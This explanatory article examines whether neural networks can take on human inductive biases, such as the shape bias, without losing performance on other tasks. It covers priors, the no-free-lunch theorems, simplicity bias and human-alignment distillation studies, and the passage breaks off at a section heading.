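# Can machine learners be given human inductive biases without losing performance on other tasks?

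## Inductive bias, human bias and what counts as a distortion

Machine learning fits a program to examples instead of having someone write its rules. The examples never cover every case the program will meet, so it has to generalise from them, and there is always more than one way to do that. An inductive bias is whatever, other than the training data, leads a learner to one generalisation rather than another that fits the data equally well. People have inductive biases too, and psychologists have spent decades measuring them. Neural networks, the programs behind most current AI, often have different ones, and they fail on inputs that people find easy. Researchers have therefore tried to make networks' biases more like human ones, but they still disagree about whether a network can take on human biases without getting worse at something else.

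### What a learner adds to its data

Suppose a fruit packer trains a program to tell apples from pears, using photographs in which every apple is red and every pear is green. The program might learn to sort by colour or by shape. Both rules get every training photograph right, and they disagree only on fruit unlike any in the photographs, such as a green apple.

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that a learner without any bias would be stuck at this point. Gordon and desJardins quote his definition of bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", apart from strict consistency with the examples. To see why a learner needs bias, suppose each fruit has one of two colours and one of two shapes, which gives four kinds of fruit. A rule assigns "apple" or "pear" to each kind, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. The training photographs settle two of the four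 assignments, so four rules still fit. Two of those label the green apple an apple and two label it a pear. A learner that treats the four alike has no basis for choosing, and more photographs of red apples and green pears would not help. In general, with n possible inputs and m of them seen, 2ⁿ⁻ᵐ rules fit the examples, and exactly half of them give each answer on any unseen input, so a learner that treats them alike can only recall its examples.

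In the language of probability the bias becomes a prior over functions: a weight p(f) that each candidate rule f carries before any data arrive. Bayes' rule then gives the weight after seeing data D:

p(f | D) ∝ p(D | f) · p(f)

All four surviving rules fit the photographs perfectly, so p(D | f) is the same for each, and their weights keep the proportions they had at the start. Suppose these weights are 0.6 for the shape rule, 0.3 for the colour rule, and 0.05 for each of two odder rules (one calls both unseen kinds apples, the other calls both pears). The green apple is then classed as an apple with probability 0.65. Swapping the weights on shape and colour lowers that probability to 0.35, even though the photographs are the same.

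A network stores no such list of weights over rules. Its closest equivalent is the share of its possible internal settings that compute each rule. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) used simple geometric figures to create a problem similar to the fruit packer's. Colour, shape, size and orientation each predicted the label perfectly during training, but conflicted in the test images. Networks of three quite different designs relied mainly on colour. They were nearly 100% accurate when colour determined the correct label, and two of the designs were at chance when any other cue did. Scimeca and colleagues suggest this happens because colour takes a shorter description than shape, and far more of a network's possible settings implement rules with short descriptions, so training tends to produce such a rule.

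Nothing in the training images showed that the rule these networks learned was wrong. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives the example of a network that learned to tell stars from moons by their position in the picture. Its designers meant it to use shape, but nothing in the training set indicated that.

### Where a model's bias comes from

A network consists of units joined by weighted links, and training adjusts the weights. Five things besides the current training examples affect which rule the network learns.

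| Source | What it could do to the fruit classifier | What a developer can still change after training |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture: how the units connect | Filters that repeat across the image make the fruit's position matter less | Little, short of adding parts |
| Initial weights: where training starts | Weights from an earlier task may already pick out outlines | The start is past, but the trained weights are the start for the next task |
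| Earlier data | Years of photographs with varied lighting make colour a poor guide | Nobody can take the old data back out cleanly; new data can go on top |
| Objective: the quantity that training minimises | A penalty on large weights favours some rules over others | Free to choose for each new round of training |
| Optimiser: the procedure that adjusts the weights | Different step sizes may lead to different rules | Free to choose for each new round of training |

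Earlier training data can count as part of a network's inductive bias because the definition is relative to a particular learning task. In the fruit task, the fruit photographs are the data, and whatever the network saw before them is part of its bias. Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, repeat a description of priors and built-in structure as "training data in disguise" and list several ways to produce the same preference. A designer who wants the answer to stay the same when the fruit moves across the picture can build that into the architecture, average the network's answers over shifted copies of the picture, or train on shifted copies.

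Training data can also create a bias quickly. In *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, Feinman and Lake (2018) trained a small network on made-up names that always matched an object's shape, while colour and texture varied. Before training, the network matched new objects by shape about a third of the time, which is chance level. After three examples in each of four categories, it did so 80% of the time, for shapes and names that were not in its training data. Networks trained on colour-based names developed a colour bias instead, and needed fewer examples to do so.

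Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, trained 430 models of four architectures to test how much a model's architecture constrains its inductive bias. They found good initial weights through meta-learning, which trains a model on many related tasks so that it learns new tasks of that kind quickly. One task was to infer a rule about coloured shapes from five labelled examples. From random initial weights, accuracy after 200 training steps ranged from 64% to 73%, depending on the architecture and on how the inputs were coded. From meta-learned weights, it ranged from 82% to 86% after a single step. Meta-learning thus removed most of the difference between designs, which is encouraging for efforts to shift an existing model's bias through its weights. But the acquired biases did not generalise far, and all four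 architectures did badly on problems very different from those used in meta-training.

The usual way to change a finished model is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. But even with its weights frozen, a deployed model's bias depends partly on how its user phrases things. Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities*, gave three models that handle both pictures and text a few examples of a made-up category, such as a "dax", in which colour and shape were equally good guides. The models generally extended the name by shape, but their answers moved toward colour when the examples came as text that mentioned colour before shape.

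### Human biases, and how to read them off people

The most studied human example is the shape bias. Two- and three-year-olds who hear a new noun extend it to objects of the same shape rather than the same size or texture, a finding from 1988 that *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) summarises. Experience can produce this bias in children much as it does in networks. Feinman and Lake modelled their network training on an experiment in which 17-month-olds played once a week, for seven weeks, with objects given four invented names according to their shape. These toddlers then extended new names by shape, unlike toddlers who had not taken part in the play sessions. "Human bias" below therefore means a bias that people have, whether innate or learned.

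Qiu and Leong (2026), in *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, tested 24 children aged five to seven and an image network on learning a new category from six pairs of pictures, with as few as one pair labelled. When only one pair was labelled and the pairs made the relevant feature easy to spot, the children were right every time on categories defined by shape and 69% of the time on those defined by size. The network scored 53% on shape and 91% on size.

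People also lean toward short rules. Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022), in *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases*, found that people describing patterns of coloured tiles mostly give descriptions shorter than a list of positions. In language, the standard example of a human bias is the one toward hierarchy. English turns "the boy who is smiling is happy" into a question by moving the second "is" to the front. A child could guess that the rule is to move the first "is", which works for "the boy is happy" and most other short sentences, but the correct rule is to move the "is" of the main clause, which depends on the sentence's nested structure. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, report that researchers long thought neural networks needed a bias toward hierarchy and recursion to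 make up for their weak biases, and built networks that included it.

Much of a prior is hard to put into words, so asking people what they expect reveals little. Psychologists can instead measure priors with two indirect methods that come with a mathematical guarantee.

Iterated learning works like the children's game in which a whispered message passes down a line. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, illustrate it with lifespans:

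1. A participant hears that a man is, say, 40, and guesses how long he will live.
2. The experimenter draws a new age at random between 1 and that guess.
3. The next participant (or the same one, later) hears the new age and makes a new guess.
4. The chain continues until the spread of guesses across many such chains stops changing.

The final guesses reflect the prior, whatever age started the chain. Each participant sees data d (a current age) and draws a hypothesis h (a lifespan) from p(h | d), and the experimenter then draws the next d from p(d | h). If the hypotheses already follow the prior p(h), then h and d jointly follow p(h) · p(d | h), and drawing a new h given d leaves that joint distribution unchanged. The prior is the only distribution of hypotheses that the procedure leaves unchanged, and chains that start elsewhere move toward it. When people estimate how often one of two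 outcomes occurs, the chains move toward almost never or almost always, which reflects an expectation that frequencies are extreme. A single estimate would barely show this expectation, because the data the participant sees outweigh it.

The proof requires participants to share a prior, reason by Bayes' rule, and choose hypotheses in proportion to their probability rather than always choosing the most likely one. When people do otherwise, the end point depends on both their prior and how they choose hypotheses.

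*Gibbs Sampling with People* (Harrison, Adolfi and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method that requires even less from participants at each step. To find out which colours people associate with the word "lavender", the experimenters described each colour by its hue, saturation and lightness, and started from a random colour. One participant used a slider to adjust only the hue until the colour best matched the word. The next participant started from that result and adjusted another of the three values, and so on for 30 turns. Harrison and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions about noisy choice, the colours visited settle into a distribution proportional to exp(γ · ℓ(z)), where ℓ(z) is how well colour z fits the word and γ is larger when people's judgements are less noisy. New participants rated these colours as better matches than colours from an older method that offered two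 options at a time. When participants fill in tiles instead of moving sliders, the same procedure yields the patterns that people expect to see.

The results of both methods describe the people who took part. Harrison and colleagues warn that colour naming varies between cultures, so people elsewhere may not share American participants' idea of "lavender". The same caution applies to any model made "more human" with such data. Researchers can also run these methods on machines, which lets them compare machines and people directly. Zhu and Griffiths ran iterated learning on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023, and recovered priors close to the human ones for lifespans, coin flips and causes, although they had to compare the curves for coin flips and causes by eye.

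### Two other things called bias

Everyday English uses "bias" for faults, two of which are easy to confuse with inductive bias. The first is reasoning error. An example is the argument that all apples are fruit, some fruit is green, and so some apples are green. The argument is invalid, but many people accept it because they have seen green apples and know the conclusion is true. Griffiths and colleagues note that knowledge of the world also interferes with language models' judgements of validity. Logic can determine whether the apple argument is valid, but not whether the fruit packer's examples were about colour or shape.

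An inductive bias can produce social prejudice without any error in fitting the data. When Scimeca and colleagues trained networks on photographs of faces in which age, gender and ethnicity predicted the label equally well, the networks relied most on ethnicity. The resulting classifier treats people by their group, which would be wrong even if its predictions were accurate.

Human answers collected to teach a network about shape reflect people's mistakes and prejudices as well as their useful expectations. A method that trains a model to answer more like people will not separate these unless someone designs it to.

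### When a change of bias is a loss

Replacing a preference for colour with a preference for shape does not in itself distort anything, since both rules fit the photographs equally well. Only the model's scores can show whether it has lost something, and finding out requires two kinds of measurement.

The first is human match, meaning how closely a model's answers, errors or internal similarities fit those measured in people. (Much of the literature calls this "human alignment", but here alignment means making AI systems act on human values and intentions. Researchers in that field care about human match because a model that generalises as people do might also extend human values as people would.) How well a model matches people can depend on the measure. In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) gave objects made-up names, altered the pictures step by step, and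 collected 2,400 human ratings of whether the name still applied. For both the people and five vision-language models, changes of shape counted against the name more than changes of texture did. But the models still accepted the name for altered objects when people no longer did. A score based on the ranking of changes would therefore show a closer match than one based on where the name stops applying.

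The second measurement is ordinary performance on each task. Let λ be how strongly a method pushes the model toward human answers, with λ = 0 for the untouched model. M(λ) is how closely the model matches humans, and Pₖ(λ) is its score on task k. The drop in performance on task k is Pₖ(0) − Pₖ(λ). Plotting Pₖ against M gives one curve per task. A fair comparison also needs a control model that gets the same amount of extra training without the human signal, because any further training can damage what a network has already learned.

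A falling curve can mean different things depending on the task.

- **The same task.** The fruit classifier now goes by shape and gets worse at the red apples and green pears it used to sort perfectly, perhaps because outlines are harder to read than colours when fruit overlaps.
- **Transfer tasks.** The packer reuses the network to judge ripeness. Ripeness depends on colour, and the network's representation (the list of numbers by which it encodes each picture) no longer keeps much colour in it.
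- **Tasks at which people themselves do badly.** In Qiu and Leong's experiment, when the pictures in a pair differed in several respects at once, the children scored between 48% and 62% on categories defined by size, about what guessing gives. The network scored 100%. A network that matched those children perfectly would have to give up nearly half its score.

Whether that last loss occurs depends partly on how human match is defined. If it includes copying people's failures, a perfect match cannot outperform people, so the loss is unavoidable. If it covers only the choice among answers that the data support equally well, the loss is avoidable, and experiments must test whether it happens. Studies that report only an average over many tasks can hide any of the three losses, because the average can stay level even when performance on one task collapses.

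A fall in a task's curve also depends on the training method. To show that a trade-off is unavoidable, researchers would have to rule out every method that might reach the same human match with the old scores intact, which is much harder than showing that one method failed. Three views lead to different predictions about the curves. The first is that any move toward people lowers the curve of at least one task. The second is that human biases make better learners because they suit the world that people and machines both have to deal with, so the curves of most useful tasks should rise. The third is that losses come from the training method, which overwrites things the model had learned while bringing it closer to people, and that a more careful method would keep the curves level.

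## The view that every gain must be paid for elsewhere

A classifier that sorts fruit by shape will do badly if the packer later wants it sorted by ripeness. On the first of the three views, that loss follows from a general law that whatever a learner gains on some tasks by changing its bias, it loses on others. The no-free-lunch theorem establishes part of this law. The dispute is over whether the losses fall on tasks that anyone cares about.

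*The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) proves the theorem for supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples labelled with the right answer. Roughly, given any two learning algorithms, each makes fewer errors than the other on an equal number of tasks. *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance* (Schaffer, 1994) states the result as a balance, in which any success beyond guessing in some situations comes with an equal amount of failure in others.

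For tasks with two labels, the theorem is that every learner A satisfies

average over all f of error(A, f) = 1/2

where f runs over all the ways of labelling the inputs, with equal weight on each, and the error counts only inputs that were missing from the training examples. The tie also depends on scoring each answer as simply right or wrong. In a working paper from 1995, Wolpert showed that differences between algorithms do appear when the score is squared error.

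### Sixteen sorting tasks

A small case can be proved with the packer's four kinds of fruit. Suppose a machine sends each kind to a left or right bin. A task is any assignment of kinds to bins, so there are again 16 tasks. Some are sensible, such as apples left and pears right, and some are odd, such as everything left except red pears. The machine is shown where three kinds go and must predict the bin for the fourth, green apples.

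The three known bins can form 2³ = 8 patterns. Each pattern fits exactly two tasks, which differ only in where the green apples go. A learner is any rule that gives an answer for each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible learners. Any answer to a pattern is right in one of its two tasks and wrong in the other. Each of the 256 learners is therefore right in 8 of the 16 tasks, or 50%.

Two of the 256 learners are especially interesting. The shape learner sends green apples where the red apples went, and the colour learner sends them where the green pears went.

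| Where green apples really go | Tasks | Shape learner | Colour learner | Total weight, all tasks equal | Total weight, shape tasks favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With both red apples and green pears | 4 | Right | Right | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| With red apples only | 4 | Right | Wrong | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| With green pears only | 4 | Wrong | Right | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| With neither | 4 | Wrong | Wrong | 0.25 | 0.20 |

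At equal weights, switching from colour to shape gains the four tasks in the second row and loses the four in the third. The last column gives a weight of 0.15 to each of the two tasks that sort purely by shape (apples left and pears right, or the reverse) and 0.05 to each of the other fourteen. With these weights, the shape learner averages 60% and the colour learner 40%, and none of the 256 learners does better than 60%. But the shape learner still fails on the same eight tasks, and it is wrong every time on the two that sort purely by colour. Its average is higher only because the tasks it fails on have become rarer, and weights that favoured colour would reverse the result.

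The same argument covers any shift toward human answers. If Pₖ(λ) is the score on task k after a push of strength λ, and k runs over all possible tasks, then

Σₖ [Pₖ(λ) − Pₖ(0)] = 0

for every λ. A change to even one answer on an unseen input helps on half of the tasks that fit the data and hurts on the other half. This holds for any architecture and any training method, however careful.

Larger cases work the same way. In *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) imagine someone who has tasted six of eight possible kinds of oatmeal and has to predict whether the other two are tasty. Four tasks remain, one for each combination of tasty and not tasty. Every learner gets both predictions right in one task, one right in two tasks, and neither right in the last. All learners therefore have the same spread of scores as well as the same average.

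Cross-validation, the standard way to choose among algorithms, holds back some of the data and keeps the algorithm that best predicts the part held back, while "anti-cross-validation" keeps the one that predicts it worst. Wolpert concluded that the two procedures do equally well when averaged over all tasks, though few scientists would accept this in practice.

### A fixed budget of learning

An average over all possible tasks may seem to have little to do with practice, because the number of tasks grows so fast with the number of inputs. *The Eigenlearning Framework* (Simon, Dickens and colleagues, 2021) proved a version of the result that needs far fewer tasks. It applies to kernel regression, which predicts the value at a new input from that input's similarity to the training inputs. Very wide neural networks behave much like kernel regression.

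Simon and colleagues define the "learnability" of a target function as the average, over all inputs, of its true value times the value the method learns, with the target scaled so that its average square is 1. They then add up learnability over any complete set of functions, meaning non-overlapping functions whose multiples can be added to build every other function. The total equals the number of training examples, or less if the method uses regularisation.

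An example with two inputs, one of them used for training, shows why. Suppose the method guesses the value at the unseen input by multiplying the known value by a similarity r. If the true values are 1 and 1, the learned values are 1 and r, and the learnability is (1 + r)/2. If the true values are 1 and −1, the learnability is (1 − r)/2. The two learnabilities add up to 1 for any r. Raising r from 0 to 0.6 increases the first from 0.5 to 0.8 and reduces the second from 0.5 to 0.2.

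In a larger test with ten points on a circle and ten functions, total learnability matched the number of examples exactly for kernel regression and approximately for wide networks. This is probably the best mathematical support the view has, since ten functions are few enough to read through. But a complete set includes both smooth functions and jagged ones that jump up and down between neighbouring inputs. A shift in bias could make some functions more learnable while reducing learnability only for jagged functions that nobody needs. Total learnability also grows with every new example.

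### Limits that machines do not share

Under both theorems, a shift toward human biases reduces performance on other tasks exactly as much as a shift away from them. Griffiths (2020) argues in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* that human minds are adapted to three limits, which is a reason to expect that human biases in particular may suit machines badly.

The first is time, since a whole life lasts less than a million hours and a person who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would die before seeing that many. People therefore need strong biases to learn from few examples. By contrast, GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, trained on more than 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). A person talking without pause would need over 5,000 years to say that much.

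The second limit is computation. People have only one brain to solve every problem, so they break problems into subgoals. The fastest human solvers of the Rubik's cube need around 50 moves, using subgoals such as completing one side first. Computers have found the shortest solution from every position, which never takes more than 20 moves. Those solutions fill a gigantic table, while the human methods fit in a booklet. Go experts have called some AI systems' moves alien because they could not find the goal behind them.

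The third is communication. People have to share what they know through language and teaching, while one machine can copy what it has learned directly to another.

Copying people could worsen performance on the cube, since a program that solved it as people do would use some 30 moves more than necessary. The limit on time gives less reason to expect a loss. A prior matters most when data are scarce, and examples outweigh it as they accumulate. A machine with plenty of data should therefore lose little from a mild human preference, as long as that preference gives the right answer some weight.

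Griffiths does not argue against copying people, and describes cases where machines face human limits too. Some sciences, such as cosmology, have little data to learn from, and software that adapts to a new user has to learn quickly or the user will stop using it. A space probe with little power and a slow link to Earth faces much the same combination of limits as a person. A human bias might help in all of these cases.

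### Real tasks are not a random draw

The equal weighting of tasks drew objections at once. Rao, Gordon and Spears (1995), in *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, agreed that Schaffer's law is true, but argued that adding up performance without considering how probable each task is makes sense only in a uniformly random universe. Sterkenburg and Grünwald go further. Weighting the sixteen sorting tasks equally assumes that the three known bins carry no information about the fourth, so all learners tie because there is nothing to learn. They keep a weaker claim that needs no weights: for any learner that works from data alone, there is some task on which it does badly and another learner does well.

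In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) try to identify which tasks are common in the real world. They measure a task by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs its labels. Nearly all possible tasks have no description much shorter than the full list of labels. For instance, 20 yes-or-no features give about a million possible inputs, so a task is a list of about a million labels. Fewer than one in 10²⁹ of these lists has a description at least 100 bits shorter than the list itself. By contrast, when Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of real image collections and tables from many fields, most shrank to well below the size that random labels would need.

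Short descriptions also make learning possible, for a reason that one inequality captures. If a rule takes K bits to write down and makes a certain share of errors on n training examples, then with probability 1 − δ its error on new cases from the same source is at most

training error + √[(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

If a rule fits 20,000 examples perfectly and takes 100 bits to write down, then with 99% confidence it will err on at most 4.3% of new cases. If it takes 1,000 bits, the limit rises to about 13%. This guarantee is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem because no short rule fits patternless labels.

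Neural networks seem to favour such rules without being designed to. Goldblum and colleagues turned tables, including data on airline delays and on which links people click, into small images with one pixel per column, then trained networks designed for photographs on these images. The networks predicted new cases well, even though their design looks for local patterns and neighbouring pixels in these images have no special relation. A guarantee based on the shortness of the learned rules accounted for most of that success.

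In a second test, on number sequences, GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probability to sequences that needed longer formulas, and larger versions did so more strongly. Even GPT-2 with random weights, before any training, favored simple, repetitive sequences.

Goldblum and colleagues conclude that one flexible learner with a mild preference for simplicity can perform well on a very wide range of real tasks. If they are right, the tasks on which this preference hurts performance are mostly patternless. People also prefer short descriptions. Because networks already have a similar preference, giving them that part of the human prior might hardly reduce their performance on other tasks.

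Wolpert (2020) had already responded to earlier arguments of this kind in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*. The theorems show that a learner's success depends on how well it fits the real distribution of tasks, and they do not imply that this distribution is uniform. Knowing only that it is uneven does not tell us which learner to use. Wolpert adds that arguments from short programs rest on a prior in favour of short programs, so they predictably favour learners that look for such programs. The compression results partly answer this objection because they measure simplicity rather than assume it, but they cover only datasets that people had already thought worth collecting.

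Another problem with using the simplicity argument to show that human biases don't reduce performance on other tasks is that "sort by shape" and "sort by colour" are both short rules. Of the sixteen sorting tasks, the six simplest are the two that sort by shape, the two that sort by colour, and the two that send everything to one bin. The shape learner is right in four of those six, and so is the colour learner. Excluding the patternless tasks therefore leaves the trade-off between shape and colour unchanged.

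So the theorem implies that any shift toward human biases lowers performance on some conceivable task. Whether it must lower performance on any task that people actually set is an empirical question.

### Swapping biases between tasks

Two studies have tested how far one bias can serve many real tasks. Both work with a network's non-linearities, the fixed functions its units apply to their inputs. The common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Earlier work had traced much of networks' preference for simple functions to the ReLU.

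In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used training to find a better non-linearity for each dataset. The learned functions brought almost no gain when small networks classified images, and a search that started from the ReLU ended close to a smooth variant already in wide use. But the learned functions clearly raised accuracy when the same networks had to output the category's number as a quantity instead of picking a category. On 16 tables of real-world data, plain networks generally did worse than decision trees, an older method that splits cases by yes-or-no questions, and the learned functions closed the gap.

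The better networks generally computed more complex functions than the ReLU networks did, although low complexity was best on some of the tabular datasets. Goldblum and colleagues showed that image networks generalise on tabular data. The two findings are compatible because a bias can work well on a task without being the best one for it.

A better bias for one task might be a worse one for the next. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, tested this directly on transformers, the design behind most current language models. Their method has two stages:

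1. They trained a transformer on one task and adjusted its non-linearities at the same time, treating each as a line with many movable bends. Part of the data served only to tune these shapes. Several models with different starting weights usually shared them, so that the shapes would suit the task and not one particular set of weights.
2. They froze the shapes, discarded the weights, and trained a new model from scratch, either on the same task or on a different one.

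The second-stage model differs from an ordinary transformer only in its frozen shapes, so any difference in how it learns comes from the changed bias.

The first tests used eight small algorithmic tasks, such as adding four-digit numbers, checking whether parentheses balance, and computing nested sums. On addition and nested sums, the tuned models learned two to three times as fast as a standard transformer. On nested sums, they also solved new problems that the standard model got wrong despite fitting its training data perfectly. Results varied less from one random start to another. A standard transformer fails completely at copying sequences longer than any in training. Adding tuned shapes to an existing partial remedy raised accuracy on such sequences but did not solve the problem.

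Teney and colleagues then swapped the shapes between tasks. The gains carried over mainly between closely related tasks, such as ordinary addition and addition with the digits reversed. Many of the other swaps left the model worse than a standard transformer, as the first view predicts. Seven of the eight tasks have short descriptions (the eighth is rote learning of an arbitrary table of numbers), so the losses are unlikely to be confined to patternless tasks. The size of the losses is harder to judge. Both kinds of model eventually reach a perfect score on several tasks, so the comparison used accuracy after a fixed number of training steps, and some of the apparent losses may only reflect slower learning.

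On language, by contrast, specialising the shapes for one kind of text did little harm on other kinds, but it also brought little benefit. On a set of simple children's stories, the tuned shapes raised the share of correctly predicted tokens by less than one percentage point for most model sizes, and by 2.4 points at best. On web text, reusing shapes from a two-layer model in a twelve-layer one lowered the prediction loss from 3.72 to 3.68. Gains were relatively larger on computer code. When Teney and colleagues swapped shapes among seven datasets of English and code, perplexity changed very little.

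These models were tiny by current standards, and Teney and colleagues say that the effects may vanish with more data. They also leave open whether the losses on algorithmic tasks are inevitable, and suggest tuning one set of shapes on several tasks at once. The 2025 study had already tried something similar with simpler networks and 22 arithmetic-like tasks. Networks with ReLU averaged 19.9% accuracy. Activation functions learned for a single task averaged 54.0% across all the tasks, and one function learned on all of them together averaged 61.5%. Some tasks may have done worse despite the higher average, but any losses the theorem requires fell largely outside this family of tasks.

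Both studies tuned their biases to tasks, and neither measured how closely the learners matched humans. Human biases come from a much wider mix of problems than adding numbers or balancing parentheses, so they might transfer more like the language shapes than the arithmetic ones. They might also include habits that suit only a slow learner with one brain. Experiments with human data, such as those on boards of coloured tiles and on reading times, test the effects of human biases more directly.

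## The view that human biases make better learners

A child who has seen one giraffe can usually recognise the next, even though a single example doesn't show whether "giraffe" refers to the long neck, the brown patches or the zoo around the animal. Proponents of the second view take this success as evidence that human biases fit the world, and they expect the same biases to help image networks, especially when examples are few.

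### How a wrong guess can help

Statistics gives this argument a precise form. Suppose a learner estimates some fixed quantity from a random set of examples. Over many such sets,

average squared error = (systematic error)² + variance

A learner's systematic error is how far its estimates are from the truth on average. Statisticians call this "bias", a narrower meaning than inductive bias. Variance is how much the estimates differ from one set of examples to the next. Relying on a prior expectation reduces variance, but if the expectation is wrong, the estimates err in the same direction every time. The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton argued in 2009 that people's simple rules of thumb can beat more flexible methods because they reduce variance more than they increase systematic error.

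Suppose the fruit packer wants to know the average weight of a new variety of pear. The true average is 180 grams, with a standard deviation of 30 grams between pears. A colleague who knows other varieties of pear guesses 170 grams. The packer can weigh four pears and take their average. The variance of that estimate is 30²/4 = 225, so its typical error is the square root, 15 grams. Or the packer can use the midpoint between that average and the colleague's guess. This cuts the variance to a quarter, about 56, but adds a systematic error of 5 grams, whose square is 25. The mean squared error is then about 81, for a typical error of 9 grams.

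| Pears weighed | Typical error, pears alone | Halfway to a guess of 170 g | Halfway to a guess of 100 g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 g | 9 g | 41 g |
| 100 | 3 g | 5 g | 40 g |

So a guess that is off by 10 grams still helps a packer with four pears. It stops helping at 27 pears, although a packer who relied on the guess less as the number of pears grew would avoid most of the later loss. A guess that is off by 80 grams does harm from the start.

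Human biases should help a network that has few examples if they resemble the colleague's first guess, and harm it if they resemble the second. We can't tell from the formula which guess they resemble.

### Do more human-like networks learn faster?

One test is to check whether existing networks that resemble people more also learn new categories from fewer examples. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, worked out in theory what they should find, then ran this test on 491 image models.

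Their theory imagines a teacher who can see a new object and a student who cannot. The teacher describes the object only by answering questions such as "is it closer to the cat than to the car?" If the student has a different sense of what resembles what, some of the answers will mislead. Let ε be the share of questions on which teacher and student disagree. Each answer then carries only

C(ε) = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

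bits of usable information, so the student needs about 1/C(ε) times as many answers as a student who agrees with the teacher completely. At 10% disagreement that is 1.9 times as many, and at 30% it is 8.4 times. At 50% the answers carry no information at all. But at 90% the factor is back to 1.9, because a student who knows that most answers are reversed can simply turn them round. Labels work much like these answers, so the models that agree with people most and those that agree least should both need few labelled examples, and the ones in between should need many.

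Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared each model's representations with over 425,000 similarity judgements from 1,200 people, then gave it between 1 and 80 examples of each of 100 everyday categories. The five models closest to people learned best at every number of examples, and the five furthest from people generally beat five from the middle, so performance roughly followed a U shape as similarity to people increased. The order was the same on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that networks tend to get wrong. By one measure of similarity to people, the closest five averaged 60% there, the middle five 10% and the furthest five 31%.

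The theory explains the high end of this U better than the low end. A network whose similarity judgments were unrelated to people's would disagree with them half the time, which is the worst point on the theoretical curve. To benefit at the low end, a network would have to judge similarity in nearly the opposite way to people. The experiment instead measured how far each model lay from the average model. Some models with very low human match, such as the BEiT family, did learn well from few examples, but probably because they had a good bias of their own and not because they had reversed the human one.

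At the high end of human match, a richer training history could have produced both the closer match and the better few-shot learning, without either causing the other. Models that had trained on a larger version of ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, tended to have both advantages, as did models that had learned by copying another network. Sucholutsky and Griffiths corrected for each model's accuracy on ImageNet, but that doesn't rule out this explanation. Human match also accounted for only about 20% of the variation in learning from one example. The link was weaker for pictures of clothing, and weaker still for handwritten digits, which look nothing like the pictures that people had judged.

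If the U shape also held for a single model as it became more human-like, the model's performance would fall before it rose. A study that stopped halfway would find a loss, even though going further would have produced a gain. Comparing finished models can't show whether this happens.

### Pushing a model toward people

The more direct test is to change how closely a model matches humans and see what else changes. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) did this for several image models in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, using a method and dataset they named AligNet.

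Their human data come from the odd-one-out task, in which a person sees three pictures and picks the one least like the other two. For a network, the researchers compute how similar its representations of each pair are and take the picture outside the most similar pair as its answer. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat because their similarities depend more on features such as background colour and texture.

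Psychologists had already collected 4.7 million such choices from 12,340 people in a dataset called THINGS. But it has pictures of only 1,854 objects, and according to Lampinen and Greff, powerful models that train directly on so few pictures overfit to them and forget many of their earlier skills. The team therefore used the human choices to adjust one model, and used that model to produce a much larger set of labels:

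1. **Fitting a teacher.** They froze SigLIP-So400m, a large model that had learned from pictures with text, and trained a single linear step on top of it. The step turns each representation x into Wx + b, with W and b chosen so that the resulting similarities reproduce human choices. A penalty kept W close to a plain rescaling, so that pictures that were close neighbours before would stay close. The teacher's agreement with people rose from 44% to 62%. The most any model could reach is about 67%, because people often disagree with each other.
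2. **Labelling new pictures.** They used the teacher to sort ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs into 500 clusters, then drew ten million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another. The teacher supplied a "soft label" for each triplet, which gives a probability for every possible answer instead of naming one.
3. **Training students.** They fine-tuned other models, the students, to reproduce these probabilities. Training one network on another's outputs in this way is known as distillation.

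The soft labels are computed from the teacher's similarity scores. If a pair has score s, the probability that it is the closest of the three pairs is exp(s) divided by the sum of exp(s) over all three. For example, if the scores were 2 for fox and cat, 1 for fox and starfish, and 0 for cat and starfish, the starfish would be the odd one out with probability 0.67, the cat with 0.24 and the fox with 0.09. The teacher was trained on estimates of how divided people would be over each triplet, so its labels also contain information about which choices people find hard.

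In the last step, training minimises

average distance from the teacher's probabilities + μ · ‖θ − θ₀‖²

where θ stands for the student's weights, θ₀ for the weights it started with, and the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when student and teacher give the same probabilities. The second term is a form of regularisation. It makes every move away from the original weights costly, so the student changes only where the labels give it enough reason to, and a larger μ holds it closer to where it began.

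### Which human judgements the students picked up

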